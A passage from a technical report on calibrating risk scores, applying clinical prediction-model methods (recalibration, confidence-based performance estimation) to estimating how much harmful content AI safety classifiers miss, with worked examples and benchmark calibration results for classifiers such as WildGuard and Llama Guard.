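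Researchers also usually can't confirm that a model has reached this level. Four predictors with three possible values each make 81 combinations. In a simulated sample of 100 patients, many combinations had only one patient, so their observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. The problem is worse for a classifier that reads text, because almost every exchange is unique.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that moderate calibration is enough to make a model safe to use. Their measure is net benefit, which counts correct flags and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

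net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of patients,

where *t* is the risk at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. A threshold of 0.2 implies that one true positive is worth four false positives. They prove that using a moderately calibrated model is never worse, on average, than treating everyone or treating no one. A weakly calibrated model has no such guarantee. The proof assumes that the threshold reflects the real costs of the two errors, so it does not cover a safety classifier whose threshold was chosen to produce a particular flag rate.

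### Differences between sites and patient groups

Pooling can hide errors at different hospitals, as it did for the rain forecasts in two regions. Almilaji, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy*, tested a model built in Dorset, which predicts cancer in patients with iron deficiency anaemia, on patients from two other parts of England:

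| Site | Patients | Cancers | Average predicted risk | Observed rate | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 1,117 | 86 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.91 |
| Sheffield | 474 | 36 | 5.5% | 7.6% | 1.38 |
| Both | 1,591 | 122 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 1.01 |

The pooled result looks excellent, but the predictions were somewhat too high in Oxford and much too low in Sheffield. Some of this error may be due to chance. The 95% interval for Oxford's intercept included 0, and Sheffield's ran from 0.01 to 0.70, so the true error in Sheffield could be negligible or large.

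With more sites, researchers can estimate how much calibration varies between them. Riley, Ensor and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The average E:O ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the ratio in a new population, ran from 0.38 to 2.72. A hospital adopting the model might find that it predicted fewer than half the cases that occurred, or more than twice as many. The calibration of a model of COVID-19 deaths varied just as widely across 24 cohorts, with an average O:E ratio of 0.65 and a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89.

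A model built from several sources can still be miscalibrated in a new population. Reps, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases*, used five US databases of patients starting treatment for depression, with mean ages ranging from 35 to 75 across the databases. In each database they built models for 21 outcomes, such as stroke and insomnia. They left out one database at a time and tested combinations of the other four databases' models on it. Simple averages of the models ranked the new patients by risk almost as well as a model built on the new database, but their average predictions often failed to match the observed rates. The exception was a combination fitted with labelled patients from the new database, which in effect recalibrated it.

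Calibration can also differ between groups of patients in the same hospitals. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, studied MUST-Plus, a model that five New York hospitals use to find malnourished patients. They compared its predictions with dietitians' diagnoses, then fitted the recalibration equation to 49,652 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022 and tested the result on 17,278 admitted in 2023.

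| Patients | Intercept before | Slope before | Intercept after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.17 | 1.37 | −0.07 | 0.88 |
| Black | −1.07 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| White | −1.17 | 1.29 | −0.15 | 0.82 |
| Female | −1.49 | 1.42 | −0.11 | 0.91 |
| Male | −0.88 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The original predictions were far too high for everyone, especially women. Based on the intercepts, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to about 18% for women and 29% for men. The model ranked risk about equally well among Black and White patients, but its calibration differed between the two groups. Differences between types of hospital were small, except that the model overestimated risk more in tertiary (specialist) hospitals.

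MUST-Plus makes a new prediction every day, and Liou and colleagues used the highest one from each patient's stay, which may explain part of the overestimate. Even if every daily prediction were calibrated, the highest of several would tend to be too high. The same would happen if an analyst used a safety classifier's highest running score.

Readers of such studies need to check how the intercept and slope are interpreted, because papers can misstate what they mean. Liou and colleagues write in their methods section that a positive intercept means overestimated risk, when it means underestimated risk, although they interpret the negative intercept correctly in their discussion. Reps and colleagues describe a slope well above 1 as a sign of overfitting, but overfitting produces a slope below 1.

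### Correcting a model for a new population

The simplest remedy is to update the intercept, which adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction. This corrects the average prediction but not the spread of predictions. It requires little local data, because the analyst only has to choose the constant that makes the average prediction equal the local event rate. Reps and colleagues suggest that this might work without any labelled patients, if the local rate is known from another source.

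The constant should come from comparing local predictions with the local event rate, not from the difference in event rates between the old and new populations. *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart disease model developed at 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model's predictions in Innsbruck were too high, with an intercept of −1.04, and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63, even though the disease was more common there. Raising them to reflect the higher prevalence would have made them worse.

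Logistic recalibration corrects the spread as well, by applying both α and ζ to every prediction. To estimate them, the analyst needs labelled local patients over a range of predicted risks. For MUST-Plus, the largest gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal was 26 percentage points before correction. Updating the intercept reduced it only to 22 points, while logistic recalibration reduced it to 3.

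Refitting re-estimates every predictor's weight from local data. It can correct errors that depend on particular predictors, and unlike the other two methods, it can improve the ranking of patients. It also needs the most labels. When Reps and colleagues fitted new weights for combining the existing models, weights fitted on 1,000 or even 10,000 labelled local patients generally ranked patients worse than a single model from another database did. Weights fitted on all the available local patients, often hundreds of thousands, gave good results.

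Any of these corrections also requires reconsidering the threshold. Recalibrating MUST-Plus lowered most of its predictions, and the share of malnourished patients it flagged fell from 75% to 35%. Recalibration had not changed the ranking of patients, so a suitably lower threshold would have flagged the same patients as before. A developer who recalibrates a safety classifier without adjusting its threshold could raise the miss rate in the same way.

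Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to correcting a model before finding out why it is wrong. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence that was built at one hospital and fails at a second because the two grade tumour samples differently. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's grading, the original model will soon be a better choice there than a recalibrated one. They also doubt that "local" has a clear meaning. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so a separate validation study for each is unrealistic. Identifying the cause of an error can help in many places. One prostate cancer model underestimated risk partly because its developers had asked every participant about family history, whereas ordinary medical records tend to mention only serious cases.

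Swaminathan and colleagues concede that finding the cause takes expertise and data that may not be available. A hospital using a badly miscalibrated model may also need a correction before the cause is found. Their argument is strongest when the labels have changed. If a safety classifier's scores look too low because reviewers have started to apply a broader definition of harm, recalibration is appropriate only if the error-rate claim will also use that definition.

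### Applying these methods to safety classifiers

Most of these methods need only scores and labels, so they can also be used on safety classifiers. Developers can test a classifier on exchanges from the product where it will run and report the O:E ratio, slope and curve separately for each language or type of use. If a new product has no labels yet, the spread of results across earlier products indicates the likely error better than their average does, as the thrombosis model shows.

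Test sets with extra harmful examples need a correction that clinical researchers already use. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested a breast cancer model on samples that included every cancer case from a large Dutch study but only some of the women without cancer. The ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) was 18.38 in these samples and 1.69 in the full study. When they weighted each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection, the ratio was 1.68. A developer can do the same with a sample of real traffic if the chance of selecting each exchange is known. Attacks written by researchers have no selection probability, so weighting cannot make them representative of what users send.

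Logistic recalibration is less dependable for safety classifiers because harm is rare, whereas event rates in the clinical studies above were mostly between 3% and 44%. According to Liou and colleagues' summary, *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* finds that the standard method may be adequate when predictions near the threshold are wrong in the same way as most predictions. Most exchanges score close to 0, far from a typical threshold, so a correction with only two parameters may not fit both those scores and the ones near the threshold.

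Acting on a risk score can also change the outcomes used to check it. If doctors treat high-risk patients successfully, fewer of them have the event, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. A similar problem arises when a safety system stops a response partway through, because nobody sees the rest. The reviewer has to either label the partial response or judge what the full response would have been, and the error-rate claim should specify which.

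The biggest difference between clinical risk models and safety classifiers is that patients' outcomes usually become known. A hospital finds out whether a patient with a low predicted risk of dying within 30 days survived, but usually no later event reveals that a classifier has let a harmful exchange through.

MUST-Plus is a closer parallel, because dietitians used its scores to decide whom to see first, and Liou and colleagues could include only patients whom a dietitian had assessed. If selection depended on the score alone, the assessed patients at each score would still represent all patients with that score. But if dietitians also sought out low-scoring patients who looked thin, malnutrition would be more common among the low scorers they assessed than among low scorers in general. Labelling unflagged exchanges only when users report them would distort the results in the same way, and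 labelling only flagged exchanges would provide no evidence about scores below the threshold. To test calibration there, developers have to label a random sample of unflagged exchanges, and label a new sample as traffic changes.

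## Calculating error rates from calibrated scores

If scores are calibrated, about 90 of every 9,000 exchanges scored 0.01 should be harmful. An analyst can estimate every error rate by repeating this calculation for each score and adding up the results on each side of the threshold. The calculation uses no labels from the traffic it describes, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on the calibration.

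### Adding up the scores

Suppose the scores are calibrated in the target population and the threshold is *t*. An exchange scored *s* then has a probability *s* of being harmful and 1 − *s* of being harmless. In any group of exchanges selected by score, the expected number of harmful ones is the sum of the scores. This fills the four cells of the table from which all the error rates come:

| | Expected harmful | Expected harmless |
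|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score ≥ *t*) | Sum of the scores | Sum of (1 − score) |
| Not flagged (score < *t*) | Sum of the scores | Sum of (1 − score) |

The main estimates follow directly:

- Expected misses = the sum of the scores below the threshold
- Expected false alarms = the sum of (1 − score) at or above the threshold
- Miss rate ≈ the sum of the scores below the threshold ÷ the sum of all scores
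- False-positive rate ≈ expected false alarms ÷ the sum of (1 − score) over all exchanges

Precision is the average score of the flagged exchanges, and the harm rate among unflagged exchanges is their average score. The miss rate is approximate because the expected value of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the expected values, but the difference is negligible with hundreds of expected harmful exchanges.

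The sums work only if the score alone decides what the system flags. Suppose 1,000 exchanges each score 0.5, and 500 of them are harmful, as the scores imply. A second check, such as a list of banned phrases, then flags 500 of the exchanges, including 450 of the harmful ones. The scores of the 500 unflagged exchanges add up to 250, but only 50 of those exchanges are harmful. A system with several stages therefore needs one final score that determines the flag. Otherwise the developer has to test calibration separately on the exchanges that the whole system left unflagged.

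### A million exchanges

In this invented example, a classifier gives only three different scores, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Score | Exchanges | Flagged? | Expected harmful | Expected harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 990,000 | No | 99 | 989,901 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 | No | 90 | 8,910 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | Yes | 800 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 989 | 999,011 |

The expected number of misses is 99 + 90 = 189, out of 989 harmful exchanges, so the miss rate is 19.1%. There are 200 false alarms, which is 0.02% of the harmless exchanges. Precision is 80%, and the harm rate among unflagged exchanges is 0.019%.

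The developer can also use the same scores to calculate error rates at another threshold before changing the live system. If the developer lowered the threshold to 0.01, the system would flag 10,000 exchanges and miss 99 harmful ones, a miss rate of 10.0%. False alarms would rise from 200 to 9,110.

More than half of the 189 expected misses come from the 990,000 exchanges with the lowest score. Each of these exchanges is very unlikely to be harmful, but there are so many that the estimate depends heavily on whether 0.0001 is the right probability of harm for that group.

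### Why a tiny error can ruin the miss rate

Suppose that one in a thousand of the lowest-scoring exchanges is harmful, rather than one in ten thousand. Everything else stays the same, including which exchanges the system flags.

| | Estimated from the scores | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges in the lowest group | 99 | 990 |
| Misses | 189 | 1,080 |
| All harmful exchanges | 989 | 1,880 |
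| Miss rate | 19.1% | 57.4% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The actual miss rate is three times the estimate, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.99 × 0.0009 = 0.00089, or 0.09 percentage points.

ECE averages over all exchanges, while the miss rate is a share of the harmful ones. In a million exchanges, an error of 0.09 percentage points amounts to 891 exchanges, almost as many as the 989 harmful ones that the scores imply. If 30% of the exchanges had been harmful, 891 extra misses would have raised a miss rate of 19.1% only to about 19.3%. A low ECE therefore supports an estimate of the miss rate only if it is much smaller than the prevalence of harm.

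A much larger error at high scores can have less effect on the estimated miss rate. If 60% of the exchanges scored 0.8 were harmful, those scores would be off by 20 percentage points, but the miss rate would be 189 ÷ 789 = 24.0%, not far from the estimate of 19.1%.

The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio shows exactly how such errors affect the miss rate:

actual misses ÷ actual catches = (estimated misses ÷ estimated catches) × (O:E among unflagged ÷ O:E among flagged),

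where catches are the harmful exchanges that the system flagged. In the example, the O:E ratio is 1,080 ÷ 189 = 5.7 among unflagged exchanges and 1 among flagged ones. The scores imply 0.236 misses per catch, and multiplying by 5.7 gives 1.35. A system with 1.35 misses per catch misses 1.35 ÷ 2.35 = 57.4% of harmful exchanges.

The O:E ratio among unflagged exchanges is therefore the check to rely on, preferably with a separate figure for the lowest scores, where it is 10 in this example. Other checks can miss the error. The reliability term of the Brier score rises by less than one part in a million. On a reliability diagram with ordinary axes, the lowest point still appears to lie on the diagonal, though on logarithmic axes it would be visibly too high. The O:E ratio for all exchanges together is 1.9, which reveals the error here, but this ratio can be close to 1 when errors above and below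 the threshold cancel. However, estimating the ratio among unflagged exchanges takes many labels.

Cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues designed for decisions with a threshold, must be read in the same way. They show that the average error within a range of scores can be as large as the cutoff calibration error divided by the share of cases in that range. The flagged exchanges are 0.1% of the traffic, so if the cutoff calibration error is 0.0001, their average score, and therefore the estimated precision, could be off by ten percentage points. The estimate of 189 misses could be off by 100 in either direction. Their general guarantee for measuring this error from a sample is too loose to help here. With a million labelled exchanges, it allows the measured value to be off by about 0.022, which corresponds to 22,000 exchanges.

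### Which calibration each claim needs

Some claims need much less than full calibration:

| Claim | What has to be correct |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | The average score over all exchanges (mean calibration) |
| Precision at one threshold | The average score of the flagged exchanges |
| Number of misses at one threshold | The average score of the unflagged exchanges |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate at one threshold | Both of these averages |
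| Error rates at every threshold | The frequency of harm at every score |

Mean calibration isn't enough to support a claim about misses. Suppose the million exchanges contain 989 harmful ones, as the scores imply, but the classifier flags only 700 of them. The overall O:E ratio is exactly 1, but the miss rate is 29.2% (289 of 989).

Calibration errors on the same side of a threshold may cancel, so evidence that supports an error rate at the current threshold may not support a plan to change the threshold. If the lowest group contained 149 harmful exchanges and the middle group 40, the total would still be 189 and the estimated miss rate would be right. But a developer who then lowered the threshold to 0.01 would expect a miss rate of 10.0% and get 15.1%.

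The miss rate can also be right when both averages are wrong, provided the O:E ratio is the same on each side of the threshold. If harm were half as common as every score implies, misses and catches would both halve, so the miss rate would still be 19.1%, but precision would be 40% instead of 80%. A correct miss rate therefore doesn't prove that the other figures are correct.

In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) also studied when a forecaster can predict the loss from a decision rule before anyone uses it, but in a different setting. Each of their forecasts is a probability distribution over a quantity, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. A hospital might book a new patient into a bed if the forecast gives at least an 80% chance that the current patient will leave within three days. Booking too early and leaving the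 bed empty both cause losses.

The usual standard for such forecasts, average calibration, requires the outcome to fall below the forecast's 10% point in 10% of cases, below its 20% point in 20% of cases, and so on. Sahoo and colleagues found that a forecaster that met this standard underestimated the cost of some booking rules and overestimated that of others. Its errors cancelled out across all patients, but not among the patients for whom a particular rule led to a booking.

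They therefore propose threshold calibration, which requires the same agreement separately among the cases on each side of the decision threshold, for every cutoff in days and every threshold probability. They prove that the predicted loss of every rule defined by such a cutoff and threshold equals its true average loss if and only if this condition holds. A rule's loss is a weighted sum of its false positives and false negatives, and under threshold calibration the predicted rates of both errors match the true ones.

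For a safety classifier, the outcome is either harmful or harmless, so the only threshold is on the score. At a single threshold, the average score must match the fraction of exchanges that are harmful, both among flagged exchanges and among unflagged ones. Requiring this at every threshold amounts to ordinary calibration. If the expected number of harmful exchanges is correct for scores below 0.02 and for scores below 0.01, it must also be correct for scores between them, and the same reasoning applies to any narrower range. In the regression setting, threshold calibration is weaker than the strictest standard, which requires calibration for every distribution the forecaster might issue. Sahoo and colleagues found that standard hard to achieve with complex models, because the same distribution rarely occurs twice in the training data.

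One algorithm for producing threshold-calibrated forecasts repeatedly finds the cutoff and threshold with the largest error, splits the cases there, and recalibrates each side with isotonic regression. The number of rounds has a known limit, but with a finite sample the guarantee covers only the data used for the correction. A developer with one fixed threshold could apply the same idea in a single step by correcting the scores of flagged and unflagged exchanges separately. The developer would use the corrected scores only to estimate error rates. As long as the system kept flagging on the original scores, the correction would not change the actual miss rate.

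The rarity of harm is another reason to correct scores on the two sides of the threshold separately. According to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one. Most calibration methods apply the same correction to every prediction, which can match average confidence to overall accuracy while widening the gap between the classes. If a safety classifier were overconfident in its "harmless" verdicts, its scores below the threshold would be too low, and so would the estimated number of misses. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class. It reduced the error of performance estimates by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

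### Confidence-Based Performance Estimation

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) turns these sums into a method for monitoring deployed models, called Confidence-Based Performance Estimation (CBPE). For each batch of unlabelled cases, CBPE estimates accuracy, precision, recall, F1 or any other measure that can be calculated from the four cells of the confusion matrix. Because the miss rate is one minus recall, an error in estimated recall produces an error of the same size in the estimated miss rate.

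CBPE assumes that the scores are perfectly calibrated in the population being monitored, and that cases with the same score always get the same verdict, as they do with a fixed threshold. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the average scores of flagged and unflagged cases are unbiased (right on average) and consistent (closer to the truth as the number of cases grows) estimates of the share of positive cases in each group.

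Anyone implementing the method should be careful with Theorem 1, which lists its terms in the wrong order. As printed, it pairs the average score of the unflagged cases with false positives. The table of estimates and the proof in the appendix pair it with false negatives, which is correct. The correct matches are:

| Average | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Average score of flagged cases | True positives as a share of flagged cases |
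| 1 − average score of flagged cases | False positives as a share of flagged cases |
| Average score of unflagged cases | False negatives as a share of unflagged cases |
| 1 − average score of unflagged cases | True negatives as a share of unflagged cases |

The paper's "false negative frequency" is the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful, but its name also makes it easy to confuse with the false-negative rate. In the million-exchange example, the false negative frequency is 0.019%, while the false-negative rate is 19.1%.

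CBPE also gives an interval for each estimate. If each exchange is harmful with a probability equal to its score, independently of the others, then the number of misses follows a Poisson binomial distribution, like the number of heads from tossing many differently weighted coins. Its mean is the sum of the scores, and its variance is the sum of score × (1 − score). For the million exchanges, the number of misses has a mean of 189 and a standard deviation of about 14, so a 95% interval runs from about 162 to 216.

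An interval for recall must account for uncertainty in the numbers of both catches and misses. For every possible pair of these numbers, CBPE calculates the recall and multiplies the two numbers' probabilities to get the probability of the pair. Adding the probabilities of pairs with the same recall gives the full distribution of recall. In the example, the 95% interval for the miss rate, which is one minus recall, is about 17% to 21%.

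Kivimäki and colleagues recommend the simple ratio of sums for large batches when no interval is needed, and suggest using it from about 500 cases. In simulations, its average error was below 0.001 even for batches of 100. But their simulated scores averaged about 0.5, so even a small batch contained many positives. Where harm is rare, the expected number of harmful exchanges matters more than the batch size. A batch of 1,000 exchanges with the same mix of scores as the example has about a 17% chance of containing no harmful exchanges, which leaves the miss rate undefined. The CBPE code sets recall to 0 in that case, so a monitoring system built on it would assign a 100% miss rate to a batch without harm.

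### How well the estimates have worked

Kivimäki and colleagues first tested the intervals on simulated data, drawing each label at random using the score as the probability of a positive label. Over 10,000 trials for each batch size, the 90% and 95% intervals contained the true value at about the stated rate or slightly more often. This confirms the arithmetic, but the test could not reveal problems with calibration or independence because the simulation guaranteed both.

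They then used eight real datasets from TableShift, a collection for testing models on changed populations. They trained a model on each dataset and estimated its performance on 1,000 random batches of 500 cases, from both the original population and a shifted one. The table shows the recall results for four of the datasets. Calibration error is a version of ECE, and it and the last two columns are in percentage points.

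| Dataset | Population | Prevalence | Calibration error | True recall | Average error in recall | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Original | 3.4% | 0.10 | 32.5% | 1.20 | 18 |
| Unemployment | Shifted | 5.2% | 0.14 | 36.8% | 0.74 | 15 |
| Income | Original | 32.1% | 0.62 | 70.2% | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| Income | Shifted | 39.8% | 5.71 | 67.9% | 5.46 | 4.3 |
| Hypertension | Original | 40.2% | 1.23 | 46.7% | 0.57 | 4.9 |
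| Hypertension | Shifted | 58.4% | 14.8 | 48.0% | 6.38 | 4.7 |
| ASSISTments | Original | 69.5% | 0.26 | 98.7% | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| ASSISTments | Shifted | 43.7% | 31.9 | 99.4% | 0.14 | 0.5 |

Across all eight datasets, the average error in recall was at most 1.2 percentage points in the original population and 6.4 in the shifted one. These figures appear to be averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. The paper labels them mean absolute errors, but an average absolute error of 1.2 points is impossible when the errors have a standard deviation of 9, and some figures in a similar appendix table are negative. The last column is therefore a better guide to the errors someone monitoring a single batch would see.

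The unemployment data come closest to the conditions of a safety classifier, because positives are rare. The model was very well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.10 percentage points, and the estimates were nearly right on average. But a batch of 500 cases contained only about 17 positives, and the estimate for a single batch could easily be off by 15 points or more. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a batch would need about 17,000 exchanges to contain 17 positives.

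Calibration error correlated strongly with the estimation error for precision (0.98) but only weakly with that for recall (0.20). Part of this difference comes from the shifted ASSISTments data, which were collected from an online tutoring system. The scores there were off by 32 percentage points on average, and estimated precision was off by 37.5. Estimated recall was almost exact because the model caught nearly every positive case, so there were few misses to miscount. The effect of a calibration error on the estimated miss rate depends on which scores it affects, so Kivimäki and colleagues oversimplify, at least for that rate, when they conclude that CBPE reduces the problem of estimating performance to one of minimising calibration error.

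Another simulation changed the mix of easy and hard cases while keeping the relation between inputs and labels fixed (covariate shift). With two input features, true recall fell from 75.2% to 64.1%, and CBPE's estimates were off by 3.7 points on average. With ten features, recall fell by 3.0 points and the average error was 1.6 points, about half the drop that CBPE was meant to detect.

A follow-up by much the same group tries to restore calibration when the population changes. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, train a second model to distinguish old labelled cases from new unlabelled ones. They then give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones, and fit the calibration curve to the weighted data. They compared this method, called PAPE, with CBPE on 959 combinations of model and US census dataset,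 using batches of 2,000 cases. They measured the average error of each estimate in standard errors, the typical random variation in a batch's results:

| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume performance has not changed | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Random variation alone would produce an error of about 0.8, so both methods came fairly close to the best possible result. The experiments gave no separate results for recall. PAPE also works best when the inputs have few features, as census records do, which makes it harder to apply to text. It fails if the relation between inputs and labels changes.

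Białek and colleagues also prove that if a metric is a simple average over cases, the error in its estimate is no larger than the calibration error. They give accuracy and precision as examples, and note that the bound may not hold for F1. For precision, the bound holds only if the calibration error is measured among the flagged cases. In the million-exchange example, if 60% of the exchanges scored 0.8 were harmful, the calibration error over all exchanges would be 0.02 percentage points, but the precision estimate would be off by 20 percentage points. The bound also doesn't cover the miss rate, because the miss rate's denominator, the number of harmful exchanges, is unknown.

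A separate group, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), reported worse results in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained models to detect three conditions in chest x-rays, using one of three collections for each model, then applied each model to all three. CBPE estimated accuracy well on images from a model's own collection, but its estimates of recall were considerably worse, and those of precision and F1 failed badly. Flühmann and colleagues suggest that miscalibration was the cause. They had left the models' scores uncorrected after a standard correction brought no clear improvement in preliminary tests. The study therefore shows how CBPE performs when its main assumption, that scores are calibrated, is false, which may usually be the case when it is applied to raw scores.

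The researchers propose alternatives that depend less on the absolute level of the scores. One takes the precision measured on labelled images from the original collection and adjusts it by the change in the average score of flagged images. It does the same for unflagged images, and the two results together give recall. Methods of this kind had smaller errors than CBPE on average. But every method did poorly when they varied the prevalence of one condition between 5% and 95%, and CBPE was accurate only at prevalences where the scores were well calibrated.

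### What the intervals leave out

A CBPE interval covers only the chance variation that would remain if every score were exactly right. In the million-exchange example, the interval of 17% to 21% comes from the scores alone, so it would be the same if the actual miss rate were 57.4%. With 100 million exchanges and the same mix of scores, the interval would be even more misleading, because it would shrink to between 18.9% and 19.3% however wrong the lowest score was.

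An analyst can account for uncertainty about calibration by using a range of O:E ratios in the equation for the miss rate. Suppose labels from a random sample of unflagged exchanges show that their O:E ratio could be between 0.5 and 3, and the flagged exchanges are known to be well calibrated. The miss rate could then be between about 11% and 41%. This range is much wider than the CBPE interval, but it is a more honest basis for a claim.

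The intervals also assume that, given their scores, exchanges are harmful independently of one another. Coordinated misuse violates this assumption. Someone testing an attack may send many versions of the same request, perhaps from several accounts, and the classifier will probably give them similar scores. If one is harmful, most of the others are too.

Suppose the 9,000 exchanges scored 0.01 consist of 90 batches of 100 near-identical requests, and each batch is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Each batch has a 1% chance of being harmful, so the scores are still calibrated. The expected number of misses is still 189, because expected values add up even when exchanges are not independent. But the actual number varies far more than it would if they were independent. The chance that no batch is harmful is about 40%, and that would leave about 99 misses and a miss rate of 11%.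 The chance that two or more are harmful is about 23%, and that would produce at least about 300 misses and a miss rate of at least 27%. The standard deviation of the number of harmful exchanges in this group is ten times what CBPE would calculate. The interval would reflect this variation better if the developer grouped related requests by account or similarity and treated each group as a unit, but only to the extent that the developer can tell which requests belong together.

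## How well calibrated AI safety classifiers are

Misses can be estimated from a classifier's scores only if the scores are calibrated, and most AI safety classifiers tested on public benchmarks do not produce calibrated scores. Nearly all these tests measure expected calibration error (ECE), usually computed on the classifier's confidence in its verdict. Most of the classifiers are language models that answer in words, so testers first have to convert the answer into a number.

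### From an answer to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a weight, called a logit, which determines the token's probability. A classifier of this kind reads an exchange and an instruction, then answers with a token such as "safe" or "unsafe". The score uses only those two tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1:

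score = exp(*U*) / (exp(*U*) + exp(*S*)),

where *U* and *S* are the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". If "unsafe" has a probability of 6% and "safe" 54%, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.1. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a classifier from the French company Mistral, applies the same formula to the tokens "yes" and "no", with a threshold of 0.5.

The formula always gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not match the frequency of harm. It also depends on details unrelated to the exchange. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose language models to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to pass it. For one model, OLMo-2-7B, swapping the letters lowered the miss rate on a set of moral judgements from 80% to 2% and raised the false-positive rate from 3% to 73%.

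Some classifiers have more than two answers. Qwen3Guard, an openly available classifier, can answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) counts "controversial" as unsafe, so its score is the sum of the probabilities of those two answers. If the model gives "safe" 50%, "controversial" 40% and "unsafe" 10%, the score is 0.5, but it would be 0.1 if "controversial" counted as safe.

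Some commercial moderation services return no score. Others return a number between 0 and 1, but the provider may not explain how it was produced. The provider could have rescaled it or combined several models' outputs. Liu and colleagues excluded services of this second kind from their study because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". A customer with some labelled exchanges can still recalibrate the scores, but can't estimate how much the classifier misses from the raw scores alone.

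Testers can also ask a model to state its confidence. Hu did this on a scale of 1 to 10, and the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six general-purpose models. But a ten-point scale is too coarse to separate a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and when harm is rare, estimates of how much harmful content a classifier misses depend on that difference.

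### The first broad study

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published the first broad test of calibration in AI safety classifiers, covering nine classifiers and twelve public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Many of the classifiers were overconfident. On one set of prompts, for example, WildGuard and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard gave most verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

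The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

| Prompt dataset | Prompts | Share harmful | WildGuard ECE | Llama Guard 3 ECE | Llama Guard 3 miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 33.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% |
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 13% | 19.8% | 14.5% | 50.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| Aegis | 359 | 65% | 12.0% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
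| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 5.0% | 13.9% | 18.0% |
| HarmBench | 239 | 100% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 2.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 1,725 | 44% | 19.7% | 20.5% | 34.9% |

Two of WildGuard's three lowest ECEs come from datasets with no harmless prompts. A classifier that called everything harmful with complete certainty would have an ECE of 0 on them. Without those two datasets, WildGuard's average ECE would be 18.1%.

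Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE on responses to jailbreak prompts ranged from 9.2% when Qwen wrote them to 37.3% when Koala did. But there were only 33 to 69 responses per model, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a harmful prompt can make a classifier more likely to judge the response harmful, which causes miscalibration. They replaced every response with a blank space and asked the classifiers to judge it. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts but only 16% after harmful ones. This would matter in deployment because AI systems refuse many harmful requests. If the reference label counts a refusal as harmless, a classifier influenced by the prompt in this way would overestimate the probability that those refusals are harmful.

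### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number *T*, which the analyst chooses using labelled examples. With two possible answers, this is the clinical recalibration equation with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/*T*. A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. At *T* = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.001 becomes 0.03. A score of 0.5 does not change, so verdicts at that threshold stay the same. To keep verdicts the same at any other threshold, the analyst has to rescale the threshold in the same way as the scores.

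Liu and colleagues chose the temperature *T* on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered average ECE on responses for eight of the nine classifiers, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and barely changed ECE on prompts for most of them. Choosing *T* on labelled examples from the same source as the test data helped more. For Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix prompts, the XSTest temperature reduced ECE only from 20.5% to 20.4%, but one chosen on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data reduced it to 16.4%.

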